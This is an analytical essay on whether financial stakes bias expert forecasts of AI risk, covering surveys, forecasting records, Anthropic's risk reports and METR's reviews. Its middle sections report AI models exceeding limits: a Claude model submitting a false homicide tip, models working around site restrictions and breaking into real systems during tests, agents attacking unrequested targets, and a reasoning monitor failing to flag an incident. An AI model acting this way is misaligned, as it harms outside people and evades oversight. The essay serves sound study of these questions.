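In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI will advance faster than our ability to understand or control it. They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes a similar figure from a researcher at Anthropic.

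This rules out the idea that a large stake makes people blind to catastrophic AI risk. It doesn't rule out a smaller effect, because the signatories chose to sign, and their colleagues may be less worried. Signing also required little sacrifice, since they asked the US government to support developing tools for slowing AI down, not to slow it down now. When very worried people resign, as some have, average concern among those who stay will fall even if nobody's views change. A fair comparison would need a random sample of employees, which most expert panels don't provide. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists in AI risk, included nine people from frontier companies.

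Salaries and share prices in AI rose greatly between 2016 and 2023, yet the median chance that AI Impacts' respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a median of 2% from a different survey in 2019. If these growing financial stakes lowered the AI Impacts estimates, something else, perhaps visible progress in AI, must have raised them by about as much.

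### Company staff and the public

In October 2026 Anthropic published *The AI expectations gap*, which compares its staff's views on AI with those of American adults. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

The gap is smaller than it looks because these figures are shares of people, not probabilities. Suppose people say they expect the discovery whenever they think it is more than 50% likely, and estimates in each group have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Average estimates of 70% among staff and 46% among the public would then produce the reported figures. Hope also influences yes-or-no predictions more than likelihood judgments, as Park and colleagues found with basketball games.

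Anthropic staff have a reason to hope for such a discovery. But people who expect AI to transform science are also more likely to take a job at Anthropic, and once there they see each new model early. Staff agree with the public about current abilities, which is some evidence against a general habit of exaggeration. This agreement is also consistent with wish-fulfilment bias, which can more easily distort forecasts for 2030 than judgments of a program that anyone can try today.

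### Superforecasters and AI experts

Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on politics and economics. In 2022 the US-based Forecasting Research Institute asked them and AI experts to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster said 0.38% and the median expert said 3%.

The AI experts gave higher estimates of risk than the superforecasters, the opposite of what we would expect if people with careers in AI were talking themselves into thinking it safe. But many of these experts worked on AI's dangers, and sceptics suspect that this gives them a stake in the dangers being real. Someone who has spent ten years trying to prevent a catastrophe may not want to learn that it was never likely, and has spent those years among people who also believe in the danger. The experts' defenders accuse the superforecasters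 of complacency. Superforecasters built their reputations on questions where predicting no dramatic change is usually right, and those reputations could not suffer if they failed to predict the end of the world.

The results for nuclear war suggest that neither accusation is the main explanation. The median superforecaster gave a 0.074% chance that nuclear weapons would cause extinction by 2100, and the median nuclear expert gave 0.55%. The experts' figure was about seven times the superforecasters', close to the eightfold gap for AI, so much of the AI gap probably comes from a general difference between superforecasters and people who specialise in a danger.

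The institute then brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not, most of them superforecasters, for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). After weeks of reading and debate, neither group had changed its estimates much. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. They agreed more about the next thousand years, over which the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm and the worried group gave 40%.

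Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) reached a similar view of the dispute in *Why They Disagree*, using language models to break down the arguments of guests on a popular podcast. On extinction, the guests disagreed mostly about what AI will be able to do and what that will cause, and hardly at all about values. Yann LeCun, who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks AI is uncontrollable, both regard extinction as unacceptable. The dispute therefore looks like an ordinary one about facts, but both sides could still be biased, because wishes would distort beliefs about the future. Koçak and colleagues analyse what people say in public and make no claim about why they say it.

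By 2026 the experts and superforecasters no longer differed much about timing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June, asked when AI would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster said 2047. If the superforecasters still see much less danger than the experts, it can't be because they expect such AI to arrive much later.

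### Forecasts that reality has overtaken

If researchers wanted powerful AI and this biased their forecasts, it should have arrived later than they expected. In recent years it has mostly arrived earlier. The median respondent in the December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, writes that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize, in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Experts surveyed in 2025 had been more hopeful but disagreed widely. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of them put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81% or more,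 and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

Todd compared forecasts from several groups, including his own as a member of an expert panel, with about 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it, and he suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. The forecasts below include some from *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, graded it in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

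| Measure | Who forecast it | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Longest tasks, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
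| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | *AI 2027* | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |

Earlier forecasts had similar errors. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3% on average, and AI experts put it at 8.6%. AI systems won gold in July 2025. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* describes a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was out of date by the end of 2024.

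Forecast dates have also kept moving earlier. Grace and colleagues' figure of 2047 was 13 years earlier than that of a similar survey the year before. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by 80,000 Hours, reports that the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus for artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas, went from 50 years away to 2031 by December 2024. Good forecasters can't predict which way they will revise, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that the earlier dates were too late.

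Some people who fear AI have predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027* describes a race that could end in human extinction. Lifland and Kokotajlo later found that, by their measures, AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace it predicted, a figure they then raised to about 75%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which three quarters of the participants gave over a 10% chance that AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Their median forecasts for tests of AI's research skills in 2025 were mostly accurate. People can therefore expect powerful AI soon without wanting it, so an early forecast is poor evidence of wishful thinking.

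Forecasters as a whole seem to have underestimated AI because they didn't expect it to keep improving so fast. Todd says he placed his forecasts between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and that the faster trend continued. This resembles the exponential growth bias that Meikle found among ordinary people. The errors in the table are less independent than they look. If one acceleration caused most of them, they show that forecasters failed to predict it, not that forecasters always expect too little progress.

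Whether AI seems overhyped or underestimated also depends on which forecasts are counted. The site AI Forecast Ledger (2026) collects what it calls the loudest predictions about AI. Four of the five it had settled by September had failed, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Loud predictions are often bold, so they make AI look overhyped, while forecasts of test scores make it look underestimated. Todd also points out that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

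### "It will come in my lifetime"

An older accusation is that people predict AI will arrive just in time for them to benefit from it. In the 1990s Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, noticed that colleagues who hoped to escape death by uploading their minds to computers tended to expect this to happen around the time they turned 70. The journalist Joel Garreau made a similar observation, and in 2007 the writer Kevin Kelly named the pattern the Maes-Garreau law.

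If researchers tend to expect AI near the end of their own lives, a 30-year-old should name a date about 50 years away and a 70-year-old one about 10 years away. Many researchers expect AI within their lifetimes, but that doesn't support the claim. If everyone expected AI in 20 years, whatever their age, then everyone under 60 who lived to 80 would see it.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala checked whether 95 dated predictions of human-level AI clustered near the end of the predictors' expected lives, and found no such tendency. Over a third of the predictions were for 15 to 25 years ahead, and experts' predictions were much like amateurs'. AI Impacts looked at the same data and found almost no relationship between a person's age and how far off they thought AI was.

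This is good evidence against the law as Kelly stated it, but not against wishful thinking in general. A 30-year-old may want AI within 20 years for the sake of her career, and a 70-year-old may want it just as soon for the sake of his health. Predicting AI in 20 years also suits anyone who wants attention or funding, because the date is near enough to matter but the prediction can't soon be proved wrong.

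### Estimates that nobody can score yet

The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold medal found out within three years that they had been too sceptical. Estimates of catastrophe don't get tested this way. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50%. If it doesn't, that won't show whether his estimate was wrong or humanity was lucky.

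Waiting a decade would do little to settle whether the worried group or the sceptics in the 2024 study are right. Suppose the worried group spread its 20% evenly over the years to 2100, and the sceptics did the same with their 0.12%. The worried group would then give ten years without a catastrophe a probability of about 97.4%, and the sceptics 99.98%. Ten such years would therefore favour the sceptics by a factor of only 1.03, although their estimate is more than 160 times lower. If the worried group expects most of the danger to come after 2040, the same ten years would be even weaker evidence.

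When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the short-term questions from its 2022 tournament, it found no clear relationship between how accurate people had been and how much danger they saw in AI. This gives little basis for using accuracy on such questions to decide whose estimates of AI's dangers to trust.

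## How AI companies assess the risks of their own systems

AI companies have to decide every few months whether to release a new model, while people still disagree about the risk of catastrophe. Their staff know more about the model than outsiders do, and have more to gain from releasing it. Outsiders can examine Anthropic's reasoning in some detail, because it publishes a risk report every three to six months and has let an outside group review several of them. Most of the evidence here therefore comes from Anthropic, including most of the embarrassing evidence, and a company that published nothing would look better by comparison.

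### From a threshold to a release

A company usually starts by defining a capability threshold, a dangerous ability that would call for stronger safeguards. It then runs evaluations to test whether the model has that ability. Finally, staff interpret the results in writing, and senior managers decide whether to go ahead.

Assessors have to use their judgment at each step. For example, one of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that could "substantially increase" a person's ability to make weapons such as biological ones. Suppose that volunteers using a model complete 50% of the steps in a planning exercise, while volunteers with only a search engine complete 25%. Assessors have to decide whether that difference is substantial. If the model gave its most dangerous answers only after testers had switched off its filters, assessors also have to decide whether those answers count, since customers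 would have the filters on.

Also, once a model gets nearly everything right on a test, that test can't show whether the next model is more capable. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it is less confident in its latest assessment for this reason.

The written judgment then has to make up for what the tests can't measure. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) considers misalignment, a model's tendency to act against its developers' intentions. It calls severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed "very unlikely", and supports this with four narrower claims, each worded only as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose the odds of such misalignment start even and each argument divides them by three. Four independent arguments would bring the odds to 1:81, or a chance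 of about 1.2%. If all four rest on the same test results, they count as one argument, and the chance is still 25%. One way this could happen, which the company lists among the report's limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

Under the policy Anthropic had in 2025, its chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" made the final decision about releasing a model. Both worked for the company that wanted to sell it, and they often had to decide while competitors were about to release their own models. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) argues that development teams in general have strong incentives to call risks manageable, because a higher rating can delay a release or require expensive controls. It adds that technical teams introduce more subjectivity when they translate their results for executives.

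### Sixteen employees and a missing answer

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* considered whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research, including research on AI itself. It put this risk at "very low", mainly because the model could not yet replace an entry-level researcher at the company. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to show this.

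Most of Anthropic's own tests of how well Opus 4.6 could work alone were no longer informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so all 16 employees would have chosen it even if they had each put the chance as high as 40%.

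Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they either had a different threshold in mind or became more doubtful on reflection. The company then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five never directly said that the model didn't meet it, and METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for counting a missing answer as a no. METR expected the company to correct this.

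METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed the five employees hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But even friendly follow-ups would skew the result if they went only to people with worrying answers. Suppose two employees answered too high because they thought the question was about an easier job than Anthropic meant, and two others answered too low because they thought it was about a harder one. Contacting only those with high answers would correct the first two answers but not the others.

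Employees could see from the survey's title and opening lines that it would help decide whether stricter safeguards applied, and a label on the crucial table referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR found five flaws that could make the model look less capable or the evidence look stronger: these two, the coarse scale, the selective follow-ups and the miscounted answer. If careless errors were equally likely to go either way, all five would favour reassurance only one time in 32. That figure overstates the evidence of bias, because the same few people presumably made all five choices, and reviewers of a safety report look harder for false reassurance than for false alarm.

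METR also thought that Anthropic had tested for the wrong level of automation, because progress could speed up dangerously before research was fully automated, if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction of research. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this in large part on its own separate tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a risky field of science.

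The survey fits Kunda's account of motivated reasoning, but it could equally be a rushed attempt to write down what everyone at the company already believed for good reasons. To tell these apart, we would need to know whether Anthropic would have accepted an equally weak survey that pointed to danger. Its follow-ups suggest that it would have checked such a survey more carefully. A company should probably check an alarming result before acting on it, but Anthropic should have checked the reassuring answers too.

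Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review, but removed nothing from it. It had the same right in October 2026, when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report's section on misalignment for METR, using only the report. They write that they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's check of the text. A veto can make reviewers more cautious even if nobody uses it, but METR still wrote that it would likely have rejected the February conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence.

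### A precaution that might not have been needed

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models, and said it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. It had concluded that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, but Opus 4 did clearly better on the main tests. Anthropic could not rule out that the new model had crossed the threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Kaplan told TIME that Opus 4 had been better than earlier models at advising novices on producing biological weapons.

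The safeguards included filters that monitored conversations and blocked dangerous information about such weapons. These filters used extra computing power and sometimes blocked harmless questions. The safeguards also included more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

Anthropic's policy required stronger protection if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not shown that the model was far enough below it. The test results for Opus 4 were ambiguous, so a wishful reader could have found grounds for doubting that the model was dangerous, and that reading would have saved money. Anthropic applied the stronger protection despite the expense, which is some evidence against a strong wish-fulfilment bias in that decision.

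But the safeguards were only a moderate burden on the company. The filters covered a narrow range of topics, so most customers would hardly have noticed them, and the company said it might remove them if further tests were reassuring. It also wanted practice with the safeguards before later models required them. The announcement may have helped business by suggesting that the model was unusually capable. Deciding not to release the model at all would have been a much harder test.

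About a week before the release, Anthropic had also made its security standard easier to meet by no longer requiring protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the weights. Its announcement listed better protection against such people as a future improvement. This looks like honest uncertainty about the model's abilities combined with practical pressure over the safeguards, neither of which requires anyone to have believed that insiders were harmless.

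OpenAI faced a similar choice in August 2026, when, according to Axios, it slowed the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical abilities in cyberattacks. A delay costs more than a filter, particularly when competitors are close behind, so this is somewhat better evidence that commercial hopes don't always decide how a company interprets an ambiguous test.

### Dropping the promise to stop

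In its first safety policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or release more powerful models unless it had adequate safeguards for them. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to stop unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. In the new policy, Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. The policy also introduced regular risk reports, which are supposed to describe the danger candidly even where a company adds little to the risk its competitors already create.

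These reasons concern competition, so they don't show that Anthropic had come to think its models were safer. Commercial and strategic pressure explains the change well, and the company more or less said so. Wishful thinking could still have affected the argument about competitors, because it is convenient for Anthropic's employees to believe that the world is better off with the company near the front of AI development.

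Every company can also make this argument at the same time. Suppose five similar companies together create a 10% chance of catastrophe, and any one of them could reduce it only to 9% by stopping, since the others would carry on. Each can truthfully say that it adds one percentage point, so all five could continue without any of them underestimating the risk.

Loosening the promise may have removed a reason for bias. Under the old policy, a high estimate of risk could have obliged Anthropic to stop, so its staff had a strong motive to keep the estimate low. In August 2026 the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and, Axios reports, did not broadly slow development. Staff can raise an estimate more easily when it has fewer consequences, but the estimate then also does less to protect people.

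The August report also changed two thresholds, one for automating AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. A company may change a threshold because it has learned which abilities matter, or because its models are about to cross the old one. Outsiders can more easily tell which reason applies if the company publishes how its current models would have done under both versions, since a change that doesn't affect any current decision is unlikely to have been made for convenience.

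### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for Anthropic and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in and submitted the form as if it were someone who might have information. *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (Cunningham, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about the submission on 7 October, more than eleven weeks later.

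Two days later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described this and other cases in which its models had submitted forms or worked around restrictions on real websites. Anthropic notified the US government agencies that owned some of the sites. The company wrote that the cases it had identified so far had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than break-ins by its models that it had disclosed earlier that year.

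After Anthropic's Claude sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, the police said that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators" and that companies must stop their systems from submitting false information (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). They also complained that Anthropic had not informed them for months (Landymore, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, 2026). Police officials later met the company's representatives (Rosenberg, *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police*, 2026).

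Anthropic and the police can both be right, because they were judging different things. The site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives, so its effect was small, as Anthropic said. The police were concerned about what the model had done and how long they had gone without knowing. If a spam filter catches 95% of false tips, a model that submits 20 of them will on average get one through to a detective. Rating the July tip by its effect therefore gives Anthropic credit for the site's spam filter.

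Anthropic had an obvious commercial reason to choose the milder measure, but "minimal" was accurate for the harm it knew about, and the company had just investigated worse incidents that made this one look small. Its actions also suggest it took the problem seriously. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, even though this makes those tests less realistic. The delay is harder to interpret, because staff may have missed the tip until October through poor monitoring, or known about it in July and decided not to tell the police.

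A dispute in June 2026 had more money at stake. Amazon had reported a weakness in Anthropic's models, and the US government took it more seriously than Anthropic did. A source quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) described the company's initial position as "this is not a real issue". Gizmodo reports that Anthropic called the software vulnerabilities involved minor and previously known, and said other public models could find them too. Gizmodo found this odd from a company that had earlier stressed how dangerous its models were. The dispute took some of those models offline, so Anthropic had a strong reason to play the problem down. But the source quoted by Axios was familiar with the administration's side of the dispute, and experts could test Anthropic's claim about other models.

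### What happened after the risk was called very low

The obvious way to test for bias is to compare a company's published estimates with what happened next. In Anthropic's first report on misalignment, written as a trial in October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called the risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe through their own actions "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026 the company rated the overall risk as very low but higher than before, although it had seen models take unwanted actions to complete difficult tasks. It raised the rating to "low" in August, after a series of incidents.

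In three of these cases, disclosed in July, Claude models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet connection, but a mistake in the set-up had left one open. Anthropic's first search missed some of its test records, which turned out to contain a fourth case, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Nobody at Anthropic discovered it until August, so wishful thinking can't explain why the February report left it out, except perhaps by making people less inclined to look.

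In September Anthropic admitted that its testing before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It also withdrew part of its July account, in which it had treated the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models repeatedly described the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. On closer study, the company concluded that the models had discounted plenty of evidence that the systems were real. In the most serious case, researchers reran the model from points in the record, adding clearer signs that the systems were real, and its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

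The July explanation was the more comfortable one for Anthropic, since a faulty set-up is much easier to fix than a faulty model. The company blamed its haste to disclose the incidents, and said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about themselves. Haste is a plausible reason for the mistake, but it doesn't explain why the first guess was the milder one. What the models wrote supported that guess, so a neutral investigator in a hurry might have made it too. About six weeks later Anthropic published detailed evidence that it had been wrong, which it would have been less likely to do if its wishful thinking had been strong.

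Anthropic had also assured Congressman Greg Casar that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the three incidents. He replied that nobody outside the company could evaluate this while it withheld the logs. The company released the record of the most serious incident, and its September assessment included tests of the claim. According to these tests, which the company ran itself, the cyberattack filters on one of its public models would have blocked all three incidents. A separate monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the most serious one because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

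Outsiders have also found problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which the model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual filters were off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic left its separate bioweapon filters off for eleven months in its exchanges with contractors. Any risk estimate that assumed the bioweapon filters were on would have been too low.

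None of this shows that "very low" was wrong, because the estimates concerned catastrophe and no catastrophe occurred. The incidents are more like near misses, and the revisions show that the company had known less than it thought. Three or four ratings from one company, all revised after the same few months of bad news, are also far too few to show a consistent bias.

The ratings would be hard to score even if there were many more. "Very low" might mean one chance in 10,000 or one in 50, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the change to "low" doubled the estimate or multiplied it by a hundred. A company could partly fix this by publishing numerical forecasts of lesser events, such as the chance that one of its models will break into an outside system within six months. If it gave 50 independent events of this kind a 2% chance each and ten happened, people could tell that it had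 been much too optimistic without waiting for a catastrophe.

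## Arguments that AI warnings and reassurances serve their makers

Nobody can yet check an estimate of catastrophic AI risk against the outcome, so people often argue about the motives of whoever gave it. Much of the public AI debate in autumn 2026 was about such motives.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

Early in September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months there, saying that the pursuit of superhuman AI was "gambling with our lives". A few days later the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He wrote that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He wanted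 independent evaluators inside every leading company, common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress in democratic countries, and talks with authoritarian governments.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and did so about ten weeks later, on 19 November. The Associated Press called it the biggest such sale ever.

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that he told CBS there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. He said the warnings made no sense to him, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons", and added that he did not know what the motives were.

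Huang's 0% is less sweeping than it sounds, because it applied only to 2030 and he called concerns about AI safety legitimate. Someone who gives AI a 10% chance of causing extinction by 2100, spread evenly over the years, would put only about half a percent before the end of 2030. But Coxon had said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, so the disagreement was real. Huang's argument about motives doesn't strengthen his position. He inferred a hidden motive because the warnings made no sense to him, so using that motive as evidence that they make no sense would be circular.

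Other critics did name motives. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that warnings of catastrophe help sell AI, because a technology able to wipe out civilisation sounds as if it could easily handle a customer's emails. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, argued that the press's obsession with doomsday distracted from the collapse of the agencies supposed to protect the public. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wanted AI regulated but warned against leaving the job to Anthropic and OpenAI. The worry is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it.

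In *The Big Whine*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) asked why executives who feared their own product didn't close their companies. He wrote that a fertiliser company that discovered its product caused cancer would be expected to stop making it. Closing that company would take the harmful product off the market, but Anthropic had already argued that its rivals would race ahead if it stopped. Anthropic's argument doesn't show that staying open helps, but it does explain how executives could fear their product and keep making it.

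Huang claimed that the companies were asking for relief from existing laws, not for new ones. He was partly right, since Amodei conceded that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, presumably because competition law limits what rivals can agree to. But Amodei also asked governments to make other companies admit evaluators. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments and audits and limit how fast AI could improve itself.

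### Alexander's answer

In October the blogger Scott Alexander replied that the stories about hype, distraction and regulatory capture were all "clearly false". He argued that experts without ties to the big companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders had given the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

If money produced the warnings, people with no financial stake in AI should give fewer of them. Alexander points out that most of the worried researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey were academics. He also names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and put the chance that it would destroy humanity at between 10% and 50%. Bengio turned to activism the same year.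 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

This is strong evidence that people can believe in the danger without owning shares in an AI company. It is weaker evidence that outsiders are as worried as insiders, since Alexander chose people who had spoken up, and a few dozen resignations are little evidence of what the thousands of employees who stayed believe. Hinton also became unaffiliated only when he left Google, after a decade there.

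Alexander's evidence that the warnings are old is even stronger, at least for Amodei. In October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry, Amodei took part in a long debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, about how to reduce them. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said in an interview that he feared an arms race between AI developers and hoped to get them to cooperate. That year he hired an adviser who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories working with an international body similar to NATO. In February 2015, before he helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

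A share sale in 2026 can't have caused a belief that Amodei held in 2013, but it could have affected how he acted on it. He had long feared AI and wanted cooperation, but he says that a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. His call to slow down was new. The faster progress and the attack by OpenAI's agents are plausible reasons for it. Another possible reason is that a leader may gain from a slowdown that keeps everyone in their places, and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was by then ahead. But Altman and Elon Musk, whose companies were not ahead, also welcomed the proposal.

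A plot may not be as foolish as Alexander thinks. A company that calls its product a threat to humanity may frighten customers and invite regulation, but it could still gain overall if the warnings make investors value it more highly. Suppose they raise its value by 5% but add 15 percentage points to the chance of a law that would halve it. On balance the company loses about 3%. If they add only 5 points, it gains about 2%. Nobody knows the real figures, so an executive could have judged that the warnings would help the company or that they would hurt it.

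The behaviour of other industries gives Alexander some support. A reader's comment on *Dear AI Companies*, a blog post accusing the companies of "doom trolling", notes that the fossil fuel industry concealed the harm it did. The makers of the Therac-25 and the owners of Fukushima Daiichi also played down danger. But admitting danger would not help sell a reactor, because a risk of meltdown does not make it better at generating electricity. Warning that an AI could take over the internet could help sell it, because such an AI would have to be very capable.

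If the warnings were mainly a sales pitch, Anthropic would be expected to make them most forcefully to investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, observed that the draft share prospectus, filed in late October, addressed investors differently from the company's other statements. A week later the company amended it to say, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #193*, that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress caused by AI. This wording doesn't settle whether the warnings are mainly a sales pitch, because companies have to tell investors about serious risks, but investors may also like the sound of dramatic acceleration.

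Serazio thinks that the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to, and that they can be both sincere alarm and advertising. Alexander's argument that a plot would be dumb doesn't rebut this, because it applies only if someone planned one. The claim that the warnings distract from AI's immediate harms is also hard to test by looking at the speakers' sincerity. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophe did not distract readers from those harms, but Bode was complaining about the press and regulators, whose space and time are more limited than a reader's concern.

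Alexander refutes the claim that AI companies invented the danger to raise their share price, but his argument doesn't refute Karpf's more moderate claim. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but that his commercial ambitions outweigh his fear, since he wasn't worried enough to delay the share sale. Karpf also thinks that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic.

### What a motive can tell a listener

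A warning or reassurance about AI may be true even if it benefits the company that issues it. Philosophers call rejecting a claim because of its source the genetic fallacy, and the way to avoid it is to check the evidence for the claim.

Sometimes a listener can't check a claim and has to rely on the speaker's word. The speaker's motives then matter, because they affect how likely the speaker is to give the same warning when there is no danger. Suppose a listener initially sees a 20% chance that an AI system is dangerous, then hears an expert warn about it. The estimates below use Bayes' rule and invented figures for how readily different experts give warnings.

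| The expert | Warns if the system is dangerous | Warns if it is safe | Listener's estimate after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has nothing at stake | 80% | 10% | 67% |
| Gains by warning | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Would warn whatever the evidence | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Loses by warning | 40% | 2% | 83% |

A motive to warn can make a warning worthless as evidence of danger, but it doesn't make the warning evidence of safety. If an expert would warn whether or not AI was dangerous, a listener who put the risk at 20% before the warning should still put it at 20% afterwards. Learning that an executive profits from fear of AI therefore doesn't justify concluding that AI is harmless.

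The same holds for reassurance. If a chip maker would call AI safe 98% of the time when it is safe and 90% of the time when it is dangerous, a listener who had put the chance of danger at 20% should lower it only to about 19% after hearing the chip maker call AI safe.

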